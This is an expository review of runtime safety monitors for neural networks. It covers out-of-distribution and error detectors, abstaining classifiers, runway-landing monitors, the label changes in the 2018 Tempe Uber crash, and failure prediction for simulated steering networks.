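On convolutional networks trained from scratch, fDBD was often in the leading group for middle and far images, while the energy score and the highest raw label score did best for near ones. On vision transformers, a newer design that the team adapted from pretrained models, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing the features from a simplified description. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best on both designs at catching wrong labels on familiar images.

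Boundary distance is a strong detector of very unfamiliar images on some networks, but the old baseline is better at catching ordinary mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could partly predict from the geometry of a network's training features which scores would suit it. Their predictions carried over well from one convolutional design to another, but on vision transformers and a set of ImageNet models they did about as well as a random shortlist.

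### Comparing an input with its nearest training examples

Two other scores compare an input with stored training examples. One is the trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the distance from the input to the nearest example with any other label, divided by the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label. The method first removes outlying examples so that one odd image can't distort the result. For an image that the network labels "cat", the trust score is 3 if the nearest cat is 2 away and the nearest other animal is 6 away. If those distances are 5 and 4, the score is 0.8, and the nearest example is not a cat, which is evidence for a different label.

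A trust score of 1 marks the boundary of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns each input the label of the nearest training example. A score below 1 means this classifier gives a different label than the network. The two labels can differ even far from the network's own boundaries, so the trust score can in principle catch errors that boundary distance misses.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed distance-based surprise adequacy in 2019 to help engineers choose inputs for testing a network. The method finds the nearest training example with the predicted label, then divides the input's distance to that example by the example's distance to the nearest training example with a different label. An input with distances of 12 and 8 has a surprise of 1.5, which is more suspicious than the 0.25 for an input with distances of 2 and 8.

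The two scores treat very unfamiliar inputs differently. Suppose an input is 100 away from the nearest cat and 104 away from the nearest other animal, and the nearest cat is itself 8 away from another animal. The trust score is 1.04, the same as for an ordinary borderline image, but the surprise is 12.5, far above normal.

The trust score does not reliably beat softmax confidence. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, note that the trust score proved ineffective on high-dimensional images. They tested two related scores, but not the trust score or surprise adequacy themselves. One is the plain distance to nearby training features. The other, Δ-KNN, compares the distance to training examples that the network labelled correctly with the distance to those it labelled wrongly.

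### When a classifier should decline to answer

Heng and Soh study classifiers that may abstain, for instance by passing a difficult image to a person. A score is good for this purpose if the classifier makes few errors on the images it does answer. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, recommend two margins, the score gap and the geometric margin. The score gap is the difference between the two highest label scores. The geometric margin is the same difference, calculated after dividing each label's score by the length of its weight vector.

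They object to softmax confidence mainly because it depends on the scale of the scores. In their example, inputs with two features fall into four overlapping clusters, one in each quadrant, each with its own label. The best possible boundaries are the two axes. With these boundaries, both margins equal √2 times the distance to the nearest boundary. The table compares two inputs, using the positions and spread of their clusters.

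| Input | Distance to nearest boundary | Softmax confidence | Actual chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.05) | 0.05 | 49% | 62% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 37% | 89% |

The margins rank the two inputs correctly, but softmax confidence reverses their order. Multiplying all the scores by about 6.7 would make the confidence exactly right. This wouldn't change any labels, so measuring the classifier's accuracy can't reveal that the scale is wrong. The margins rank inputs the same way at any scale.

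Heng and Soh prove that softmax confidence is the best possible score if it equals the actual chance of being right. The score gap is equally good if almost all the probability also belongs to the top two labels. Real networks rarely meet these conditions, so the scores have to be compared by experiment. The table gives the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged as the share accepted varies from almost none to all. CLIP matches images to written labels, EVA is an ordinary image classifier, and the test sets mix normal inputs with altered or unusual ones.

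| Score | CLIP, photographs | EVA, photographs | Text classifier, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| Score gap | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Distance to nearby training features | 9.8% | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Δ-KNN and score gap combined | 5.0% | 4.0% | 13.8% |

The score gap needs no stored data and clearly beats softmax confidence on photographs, but softmax is slightly better on product reviews. Plain distance to the training features does worst in all three columns, although it was one of the stronger detectors of unfamiliar images in Liu and Qin's tests.

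Liang and colleagues found a more worrying fault when they mixed ImageNet photographs with pictures of objects that the network had no label for. With softmax confidence and most other scores, the error rate rose sharply when the classifier accepted very few images, almost to its level with no abstention, even though accepting only the most confident answers should reduce it. The two margins and the distance to training features avoided this.

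### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Liu and Qin's benchmarks count an alarm as correct if the image comes from a different dataset than the training images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it stops the network's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes and so need different monitors.

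Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause errors. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a factor of two, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all of these images would discard four correct answers for every error it caught. Accuracy fell to 55% at a factor of three and 38% at four, but these figures don't establish how much brightening makes an image "unfamiliar".

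Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs, and even a perfect OOD detector would miss these. The team could simulate such a detector because they knew which set each image came from. They paired three standard image sets with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and used two network designs, which gave 54 test cases. In the cases most favorable to the detector, the unfamiliar images showed objects for which the network had no label, so it misclassified all of them. Even then, the perfect detector's median recall was below 93%. For distorted images and deliberate attacks, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

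These recall figures depend on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network labels 93% of familiar images correctly. Given 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images of unknown objects, it mislabels 70 of the familiar images and all of the unknown ones, and the perfect OOD detector catches 93% of these 1,070 errors. With 1,000 familiar images and only 50 of unknown objects, the network makes 120 errors and the detector catches 42% of them. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images therefore makes OOD detection look far more useful than it would be where unknown objects are rare.

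Which detector looks best also depends on whether the goal is to catch errors or unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors across the 54 cases. One of them, Outside-the-Box, encloses the features of the training images in boxes and fires when a new image's features fall outside them. It had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. The benefits of ReAct, which clips unusually large features, were clearest when the goal was to catch errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best detector varied with the goal, as fDBD did well on far images and softmax scores did well on errors.

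This suggests that monitors that learn what is normal from training data could be improved slightly by leaving out the images the network mislabels. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and there is little reason to treat those as examples of safe inputs. Leaving out such images when drawing the boxes raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

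A monitor with a good score can still fail if its threshold is badly chosen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, first chose thresholds by maximizing the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image. This happens when the data used to choose the threshold contain mostly errors. If 80% of the classifier's answers are wrong, rejecting everything gives 100% recall and 80% precision, and the resulting F1 score is hard to beat.

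### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. None of them measures boundary distance. The first checks the operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. The OOD monitor uses only the image and fires if its brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor draws boxes around the network's features for correct detections, much as Outside-the-Box does.

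The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, under a strict standard that required its outline of the runway to overlap closely with the true one. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Precision |
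|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors. But a monitor that rejected images at random would have a precision of 20%. The operating-conditions and OOD monitors barely beat that, and the combination rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance. (It may still be right to reject an image taken outside the permitted approach path, because nobody has designed the network to work there.)

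The team then added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the images. With medium noise, the network erred on 60% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, so it caught all the errors but also rejected the 40% that the network got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, which changes the four image properties less, the monitor caught only 6 of every 39 errors.

The OMS monitor did badly on noisy images. Under the strongest noise it rejected 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the correct ones, so an alarm made it more likely that the network was right. This is probably because the monitor examines the features of the runways that the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when noise prevents the network from finding any.

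### Checking the internal features of a landing system

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what a network has recognized. The network estimates the positions of four points on the runway, which a landing system can use to calculate where the aircraft is. Its output is continuous, so it has no class labels and no decision boundaries in the usual sense.

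The network divides each image into 256 patches and computes 384 features for each patch. Valentin and colleagues expressed these features as combinations of 512 learned patterns, with at most eight patterns per patch. They checked how often each pattern occurred in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. Patterns that were about equally common in all four tended to correspond to runway edges, markings and the horizon. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources tended to reflect colors and textures peculiar to those sources. By the team's measure, the patterns common to all four sources had 82% of the total influence on the position estimates.

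Their monitor checks which patterns are present in the parts of the image that the network used. Each pattern can only raise the estimated probability that the network has detected what it needs for its estimate, and the monitor rejects the estimate if too few are present. A version with 34 of the 512 patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96. An engineer can inspect those 34 patterns one by one, which is an advantage over a distance in a space of hundreds of features.

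However, the test was easier than the monitor's real task, because it compared image sections that contained a runway with sections in which all four runway corners were out of view. It measured whether the monitor could detect a runway, not whether it could detect an inaccurate position estimate. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4, so some estimates were much worse than most. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of meters. Such an error can occur even when the runway is clearly visible, and the experiment didn't test whether the monitor would detect it.

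### How an input can be far from every boundary and wrong

Liang and colleagues' four clusters show how errors can end up far from a boundary. They tested the original inputs and inputs with a random disturbance of up to 0.5 or up to 2 on each feature. The table gives calculated results for an alarm that fires within 0.3 of a boundary.

| Disturbance | Error rate | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
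|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 88% | 22% |
| Up to 0.5 | 14% | 80% | 26% |
| Up to 2 | 54% | 33% | 21% |

Without a disturbance, most errors occur close to a boundary, where neighboring clusters overlap. Large disturbances move inputs deep into another label's region. The alarm then misses two thirds of the errors, and this failure does not show up in its false alarm rate.

Liang and colleagues consider the last case less important in practice, since nobody would deploy a classifier with such a high error rate. That is reasonable if the error rate is permanent. But large disturbances, such as low sun shining into the camera, can still affect a classifier for a few seconds even if it is accurate on average, and a warning may matter most during those seconds.

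Some of these errors can be detected from the features. Every point in feature space belongs to some label's region, however far it is from the training data, and many regions extend without limit. An unfamiliar image can therefore lie far from all the boundaries, like the one at (12, 9) in the three-label example. fDBD can still detect such an image because it divides the boundary distance by the distance from the training mean, and surprise adequacy can detect it because the nearest training example is far away.

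Other errors can't be detected from the features. In the four-cluster example, a typical input at (0.7, 0.7) may move to (−0.8, 0.7). It is still 0.7 from the nearest boundary, but it now has the wrong label, and its features are normal for that label. A correctly labeled input could have exactly the same features, so no score that depends only on the features can tell the two apart, whether it uses distances, probabilities, boxes or nearest neighbors. A certified distance doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that the label is stable.

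To catch such an error, a monitor needs information that the features don't contain. This information may come from the original image or a second sensor. A moving vehicle also keeps receiving new images, so a monitor can check whether the label stays the same from one image to the next.

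## The 2018 Tempe crash: repeated label changes as a warning

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an experimental driving system in a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car struck and killed her. In the seconds before the crash, the system repeatedly changed its label for her, and a monitor that compares successive labels could have detected those changes.

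The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's automated driving system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

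### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later labels) | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates several times between vehicle and other | alternates between staying put and following the left lane |
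| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the limit for automatic braking. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The delay gave the system time to check that the danger was real, or the human operator time to take over.

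When the second was up, the system could not prevent the collision within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. (The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.)

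### How each new label erased the pedestrian's movement

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and an assumed goal. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the goal depended on the label. The system generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

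Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it therefore had no earlier positions for the "bicycle" and predicted that it would stay put. A tenth of a second later, the system had a second position. At a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian would have moved 15 centimetres between the two, too little to give much indication of where she was going. Since the first lidar detection, she would have walked about 4 metres toward the car's lane.

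Keeping the object's earlier positions might not have been enough to predict its path correctly, because the goal the system assumed for the object was a separate source of error. The system labeled the object a "vehicle" from 4.2 to 3.9 seconds before impact, then used the short history it had to predict, wrongly, that the object would follow the left lane.

Uber later corrected both faults. Its software now keeps an object's history when the label changes, and it allows for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 correctly labelled the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version also included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much the retained history contributed.

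### What a label change reveals

A label change, like an alarm from Clemont, the tool that compares each input with stored ones, shows that a decision boundary lies between two observations. Observations of an object taken a fraction of a second apart are often very similar, so the boundary is usually close. To detect a label change, a monitor only has to store each object's recent labels, without any scores, slopes or training data.

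A check for label changes can't give a warning until the input has crossed a decision boundary, but a distance measure could warn before then. The check also misses a wrong label that never changes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, measures how often a system changes its label for the same sign, and notes that a system that always gave the same wrong label would score 100% for consistency.

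A single label change may be a correction, as when a distant shape gets close enough to recognize. But a change from "vehicle" to "other" and back must include a mistake, because the object either is a vehicle or isn't. Repeated changes are therefore evidence of an error as well as of a nearby boundary.

In Tempe, the first label change was a switch from a radar label to a lidar label, so it may not have been a boundary crossing within one classifier. The later labels all came from lidar. The NTSB did not publish the scores for those labels, so we can't calculate how close the inputs were to a boundary.

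### Checks for flicker and inconsistency

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) cites the Tempe crash as a reason to check a model's outputs while it runs. Its model assertions are short programs that flag probable errors. For a consistency check, a developer specifies how to recognize an object over time, which of its attributes should stay the same, and a time T. By default, the check allows an object to appear or disappear only once within T seconds.

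For each check, the team inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand. Precision here is the share of those cases in which the model's output was wrong.

| Check | What triggers it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | the diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| TV news | a face's identity, gender or hair color changes within a scene | 100% |
| Flicker | a vehicle vanishes from a video too briefly | 96% |
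| Appear | a vehicle appears in a video too briefly | 88% |

The other flicker and appear alarms came from mistakes in matching vehicles between frames. Some of the errors that the video checks found had higher confidence than 94% of all the model's detections, so an alarm based on low confidence would have missed them. (For a vehicle missing from a frame, the team used its average confidence in the surrounding frames.)

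These figures are very good, but they don't include recall, so the checks may have missed most errors. A perfect result on 50 cases could also occur with a true precision of about 94%. More importantly, the checks detect wrong outputs, and most wrong outputs on a street camera endanger nobody. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the checks in real-time systems. They also found that a driving dataset with two frames per second was too slow for the flicker check. At that rate, the 1.1 seconds of alternating labels in Tempe would have produced two or three observations.

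To detect a label change, a monitor must also match each object across frames. Standard tracking software matches only objects with the same label, so when a car's label changes to "van", it records the car as gone and the van as new. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, avoid this by matching objects by position, ignoring labels, and then comparing the labels. If a truck and a van are close together, the tracker may mix them up and cause a false alarm, so their monitor checks every nearby candidate and raises no alarm if one of them has the old label. Combined with a second check for objects in unusual places, it filtered out faulty detections with 84% success on a set of road images, at about 20 frames per second.

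Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) report in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* that hand-written checks were hard to create and maintain at a developer of self-driving cars. It was also hard to score alarms so that a higher score meant a likelier error. They instead learned from existing data which sizes, speeds and other properties were normal. This gave up to twice the precision when searching recorded data for errors, but it did not test the method as a warning on the road.

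### False alarms and delays

Flicker is common even when nothing dangerous is happening. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, treats it as a nuisance caused by partial occlusion, blur or changes in lighting. If a confidently detected object disappears, the system keeps it for up to two processed frames. This steadies the output but hides the changes a monitor would look for, so the monitor has to check the labels before any smoothing.

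Smoothing the labels first reduces false alarms but takes time. *ESTANet* (2026), which looks for mistakes in videos of people carrying out a task, replaces each label with the most frequent recent one and compares the predictions of several detectors. The smoothing can delay its alarm by a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a faster approach for driving models that write out their reasoning, which checks whether the reasoning matches the planned path and combines the results of five planning steps over 0.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

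*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a newer monitor that uses the detector's internal activity over time instead of its labels. It was trained to recognize when a lidar system had missed a road user ahead. Using four successive frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor raised false alarms in 76% of the other frames. At a threshold that caught half, the false alarm rate was 24%. Since about 15% of frames had a missed object, only about 27% of alarms at that threshold would have been correct, too few for an automatic brake to rely on this monitor alone.

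### Whether an alarm would have left time to brake

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than 3.5 seconds after the first detection, or 2.1 seconds before impact. This estimate is cautious because 2.1 seconds is the full time the car needed to stop, and a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. Full braking from about 1.1 seconds before impact would just have been enough if the brakes had acted instantly.

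The automated system had less braking power available because its deceleration was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Based on the recorded speeds, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact.

The lidar label changed 4.2 seconds before impact and again at 3.8 seconds, so a rule allowing at most one label change per second would have triggered a warning at the second change. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives a similar rule, in which a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it. If "other" doesn't count as a class, the lidar labels would have broken this rule at the same moment. Software such as *PerceMon* (2021) can already check rules like these during operation.

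An alarm 3.8 seconds before impact would have left the system 1.6 seconds to spare, or 0.6 seconds with an extra second of smoothing. If the system had braked at half its limit from the alarm onward, the car would have stopped about 8 metres short of the pedestrian. If the alarm had gone to the operator, and she had taken 1.5 seconds to look up and brake fully, she would also have met the NTSB's deadline.

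Deciding whether to brake for such an alarm is harder. At 3.8 seconds, the system did not predict that the object would enter the car's lane. Braking would have required a rule such as slowing down for any object with an unstable label in or next to the car's lane. The NTSB's reports don't show how often that rule would have triggered on safe trips. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so one needless alarm per trip would have meant about 50,000 false alarms and one correct one.

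A false alarm is much less harmful if it triggers gentle slowing rather than emergency braking. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe in Tempe, since there were no other cars on the road, but warns against generalizing from this crash. In dense traffic, repeated slowing could cause rear-end collisions.

Hindsight also makes it easy to choose a rule that would have worked. The warning would have come later in a second case, from October 2023, when a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the taxi lost track of her 2.0 seconds before hitting her and then detected her only intermittently. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, so an alarm when the taxi first lost track of her would have left 1.2 seconds to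 start braking. But 4.8 seconds before impact, the taxi's predictions were already consistent with a collision between the other car and the pedestrian. Checking for that collision would have given a much earlier warning than waiting for detections to flicker.

### What else caused the Tempe crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the label changes, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against people becoming inattentive when automation usually works. Five months before the crash, the company had begun replacing two-person crews with a single operator. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's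 decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Some of the technical faults were unrelated to labels. Uber's system suppressed braking after it had recognized the emergency. If the car had instead braked at 7 m/s² starting 1.2 seconds before impact, with no lag in the brakes, it would have hit the pedestrian at less than 20 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the simulations, it avoided a collision because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get out of the way. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph.

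The crash could also have happened without any label changes, in which case a label check would have raised no alarm. If the lidar label had stayed at "other" from the first detection, the system would have treated the pedestrian as stationary and would not have counted her as an obstacle until she was in the car's path.

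## Lane keeping and highway driving in simulation: uncertainty and novelty as alarms

A monitor that detects label changes only works on a system that labels objects. Some driving networks instead turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, so an alarm for these networks has to use the image, the angle or the calculation that connects the two. Researchers have compared several such alarms on simulated roads. The best one measures how much the steering angles differ between several separately trained copies of the network.

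### The steering network and its failures

Most of the tests use DAVE-2, a steering network from NVIDIA. It takes an image from a camera at the front of the car and outputs a steering angle between −25 degrees (full left) and 25 degrees (full right). It learns to imitate a human driver from recorded camera images and the steering angles the driver chose. In the Udacity driving simulator, the trained network steers a car around a closed track at up to 30 mph.

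In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) count a failure only when the car leaves the road or hits something. They chose this criterion because nobody knows the best steering angle for a new scene, or how far from it an angle has to be to count as an error.

Bad weather or darkness causes some of the failures in these tests, because the network was trained only on images of sunny days. The other failures come from faults that a tool called DeepCrime deliberately introduces into networks, for instance by mislabeling some of the training data or choosing a poor learning rate. These faulty networks are tested in sunny conditions.

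### SelfOracle: how badly an image rebuilds

Stocco and Calzana's alarm, SelfOracle, is an out-of-distribution detector. Its best version uses an autoencoder trained on images of normal driving. While the car drives, SelfOracle computes the reconstruction error of each new image and averages the errors over the last few images, so that a single odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

SelfOracle chooses a threshold without examples of failures by fitting a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve for positive numbers with a longer tail on the right, to the errors from normal driving. For one set of images, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or about 0.038. If engineers accept a false alarm on 1% of normal images, they set the threshold at 0.065, because the fitted curve puts 1% of errors above that value. If they accept 5%,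 the threshold is 0.056.

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on three steering networks in 72 simulations. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. When set for a 5% false alarm rate, SelfOracle caught 77% of the failures. Its actual false alarm rate was 4.6% in sunshine but 12% in the simulations with unusual weather or light, where only 28% of its alarms were correct.

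The long lead time may be partly due to the test design. The weather and light changed gradually, so the images often looked strange long before the car left the road. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result.

### ThirdEye: which pixels affect the steering

Unlike SelfOracle, ThirdEye (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) examines the steering network. For every pixel, it computes the derivative of the steering angle, which is how much the angle would change if that pixel changed slightly. These values form an attention map. Because the derivatives can fluctuate sharply, ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps.

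ThirdEye then reduces the map to a single score. The team tried three: the map's average value, the change in the map since the previous image, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map. ThirdEye takes the highest score in a short window and compares it with a threshold from a gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does.

### Ensembles and dropout: how much the angles vary

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests two uncertainty detectors against SelfOracle and ThirdEye. The first uses the variance of the steering angles from an ensemble of DAVE-2 networks as its score. This variance is 0.02 if five networks output 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 degrees, and 17.6 if they output −4, −2, 0, 3 and 8 degrees.

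The second detector uses dropout sampling, with 32, 64 or 128 samples per image and a dropout rate (the share of units switched off) of 5%. Its score is again the variance of the angles. Networks with a dropout rate above 40% could not complete a lap.

The comparison used 265 failures from earlier simulations. Grewal and colleagues checked whether each alarm fired in a one-second window placed 1, 2 or 3 seconds before the failure. They combined precision P and recall R in the F3 score, which gives much more weight to recall:

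F3 = 10PR / (9P + R).

An alarm that catches every failure scores 88 out of 100 even if 58% of its alarms are false.

| Alarm | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Planted faults | Average F3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 12.8 ms |
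| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | about 105 times an ensemble's |

All the alarms did worse at predicting failures further ahead. With three seconds' warning instead of one, the average score fell from 96 to 80 for the ensemble of five, from 89 to 61 for SelfOracle and from 69 to 62 for ThirdEye. At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 meters in three seconds.

The ensemble of five was also the fastest, but this depends on the size of the network. One DAVE-2 network takes up only 4.7 megabytes, so a desktop processor can run several at once. Five copies of a much larger driving model would be a heavy load for a car's computer.

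### Why SelfOracle missed planted faults

When a network with a planted fault drives in sunshine on a familiar track, its camera images look like the training images, so the autoencoder rebuilds them well. In one example from Stocco and colleagues, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before that. SelfOracle's score crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road and the camera showed something new.

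The 2024 figures fit this explanation. For planted faults, SelfOracle's recall was 82% in the window one second before the failure but 41% in the window three seconds before it. A network can fail on a familiar input, as the image classifiers did.

The ensembles' good results on planted faults may not carry over to a real car. Grewal and colleagues trained the ensembles on ordinary data and kept only networks that could drive several laps without failing. The failures came from recordings of earlier runs steered by a different, faulty network. So the ensembles seem to have measured how much healthy networks disagreed about images from a car that was already driving badly. In a real car's ensemble, a fault in the training data would affect every copy, and all five might choose the same wrong steering angle.

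### How firm the ranking is

Tests disagree on whether SelfOracle or ThirdEye performs better. In the 2022 test, which used 349 failures from the same kinds of simulation, ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57. When Grewal and colleagues tested them two years later, ThirdEye scored 66 and SelfOracle 75. They attribute the change to their detection windows, which they adjusted to each recording's frame rate instead of always using 15 images. They also gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold.

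Part of the 2022 difference seems to come from a mistake in the published table. For extreme weather, the table lists SelfOracle with a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F3 score of 33, but that precision and recall give an F3 score of about 68. Recalculating all of SelfOracle's F3 scores from the table's precision and recall raises its average from 57 to about 70. ThirdEye still scores higher after this correction, but its lead is about half as large.

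The ensembles' lead is larger and more consistent, and held at every threshold Grewal and colleagues tried. Still, the test somewhat favored the ensembles. The team tried 30 ensembles and 63 dropout settings and reported the best three of each, but used only one version each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They also chose each alarm's threshold using its results on the same failures, which is impossible for failures that haven't happened yet.

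The false alarm figures are harder to interpret. Grewal and colleagues define false alarms as coming only from laps in normal sunshine, but elsewhere they describe precision as measured in unusual conditions. If the definition is right, an alarm could fire throughout every rainy lap and still have perfect precision. Leaving out false alarms in unusual conditions could make a big difference, since SelfOracle's false alarm rate in 2019 was more than twice as high in those conditions as in sunshine. The ensemble of 50 had a precision of 96%, but that may be a poor guide to how often it would interrupt a car that was driving well in rain.

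### Sensitivity as a substitute for boundary distance

None of these comparisons includes boundary distance, because DAVE-2's output is continuous. It has no rival labels and so no score gap, and nothing important happens when the angle passes from 0.1 degrees left to 0.1 degrees right. (A vehicle that has to choose between going and stopping does have such a boundary.)

A substitute is possible if engineers decide how large a change of steering matters. Let f(x) be the steering angle for image x, and let τ be a change that would be dangerous, such as 5 degrees. The distance is then the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the angle by τ. If f is roughly linear near x, changing every pixel by at most ε alters the angle by at most ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the maximum norm, the distance is therefore about

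τ / Σ|∂f/∂xₚ|,

where the sum is over all pixels p.

A 140 by 320 image has 44,800 pixels. Suppose that changing one pixel by one of its 256 brightness levels changes the steering angle by 0.0001 degrees on average. Changing every pixel by one level, each in its worst direction, then changes the angle by 4.48 degrees, so a change of about 1.1 levels per pixel turns the wheel by 5 degrees. If the average derivative triples, 0.37 levels per pixel is enough.

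ThirdEye's simplest score, the average of the attention map, comes close to measuring this distance. If the map holds absolute values in their original units, its average is the sum in the formula divided by the number of pixels, so a high score means a short distance. In the 2022 test, this score had an average F3 of 83. On planted faults it reached 98, the best result of any ThirdEye score.

There are two reasons to doubt that this result supports sensitivity as an alarm. Stocco and colleagues do not specify whether the maps keep their original units. If the software rescales each map to the same maximum, the average no longer measures how steep the network is, only how widely the sensitivity is spread over the image. The team expected attention before a failure to be weaker and more scattered, yet their alarm fires when the average is high. This makes sense if the maps are rescaled, because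 scattered attention then raises the average.

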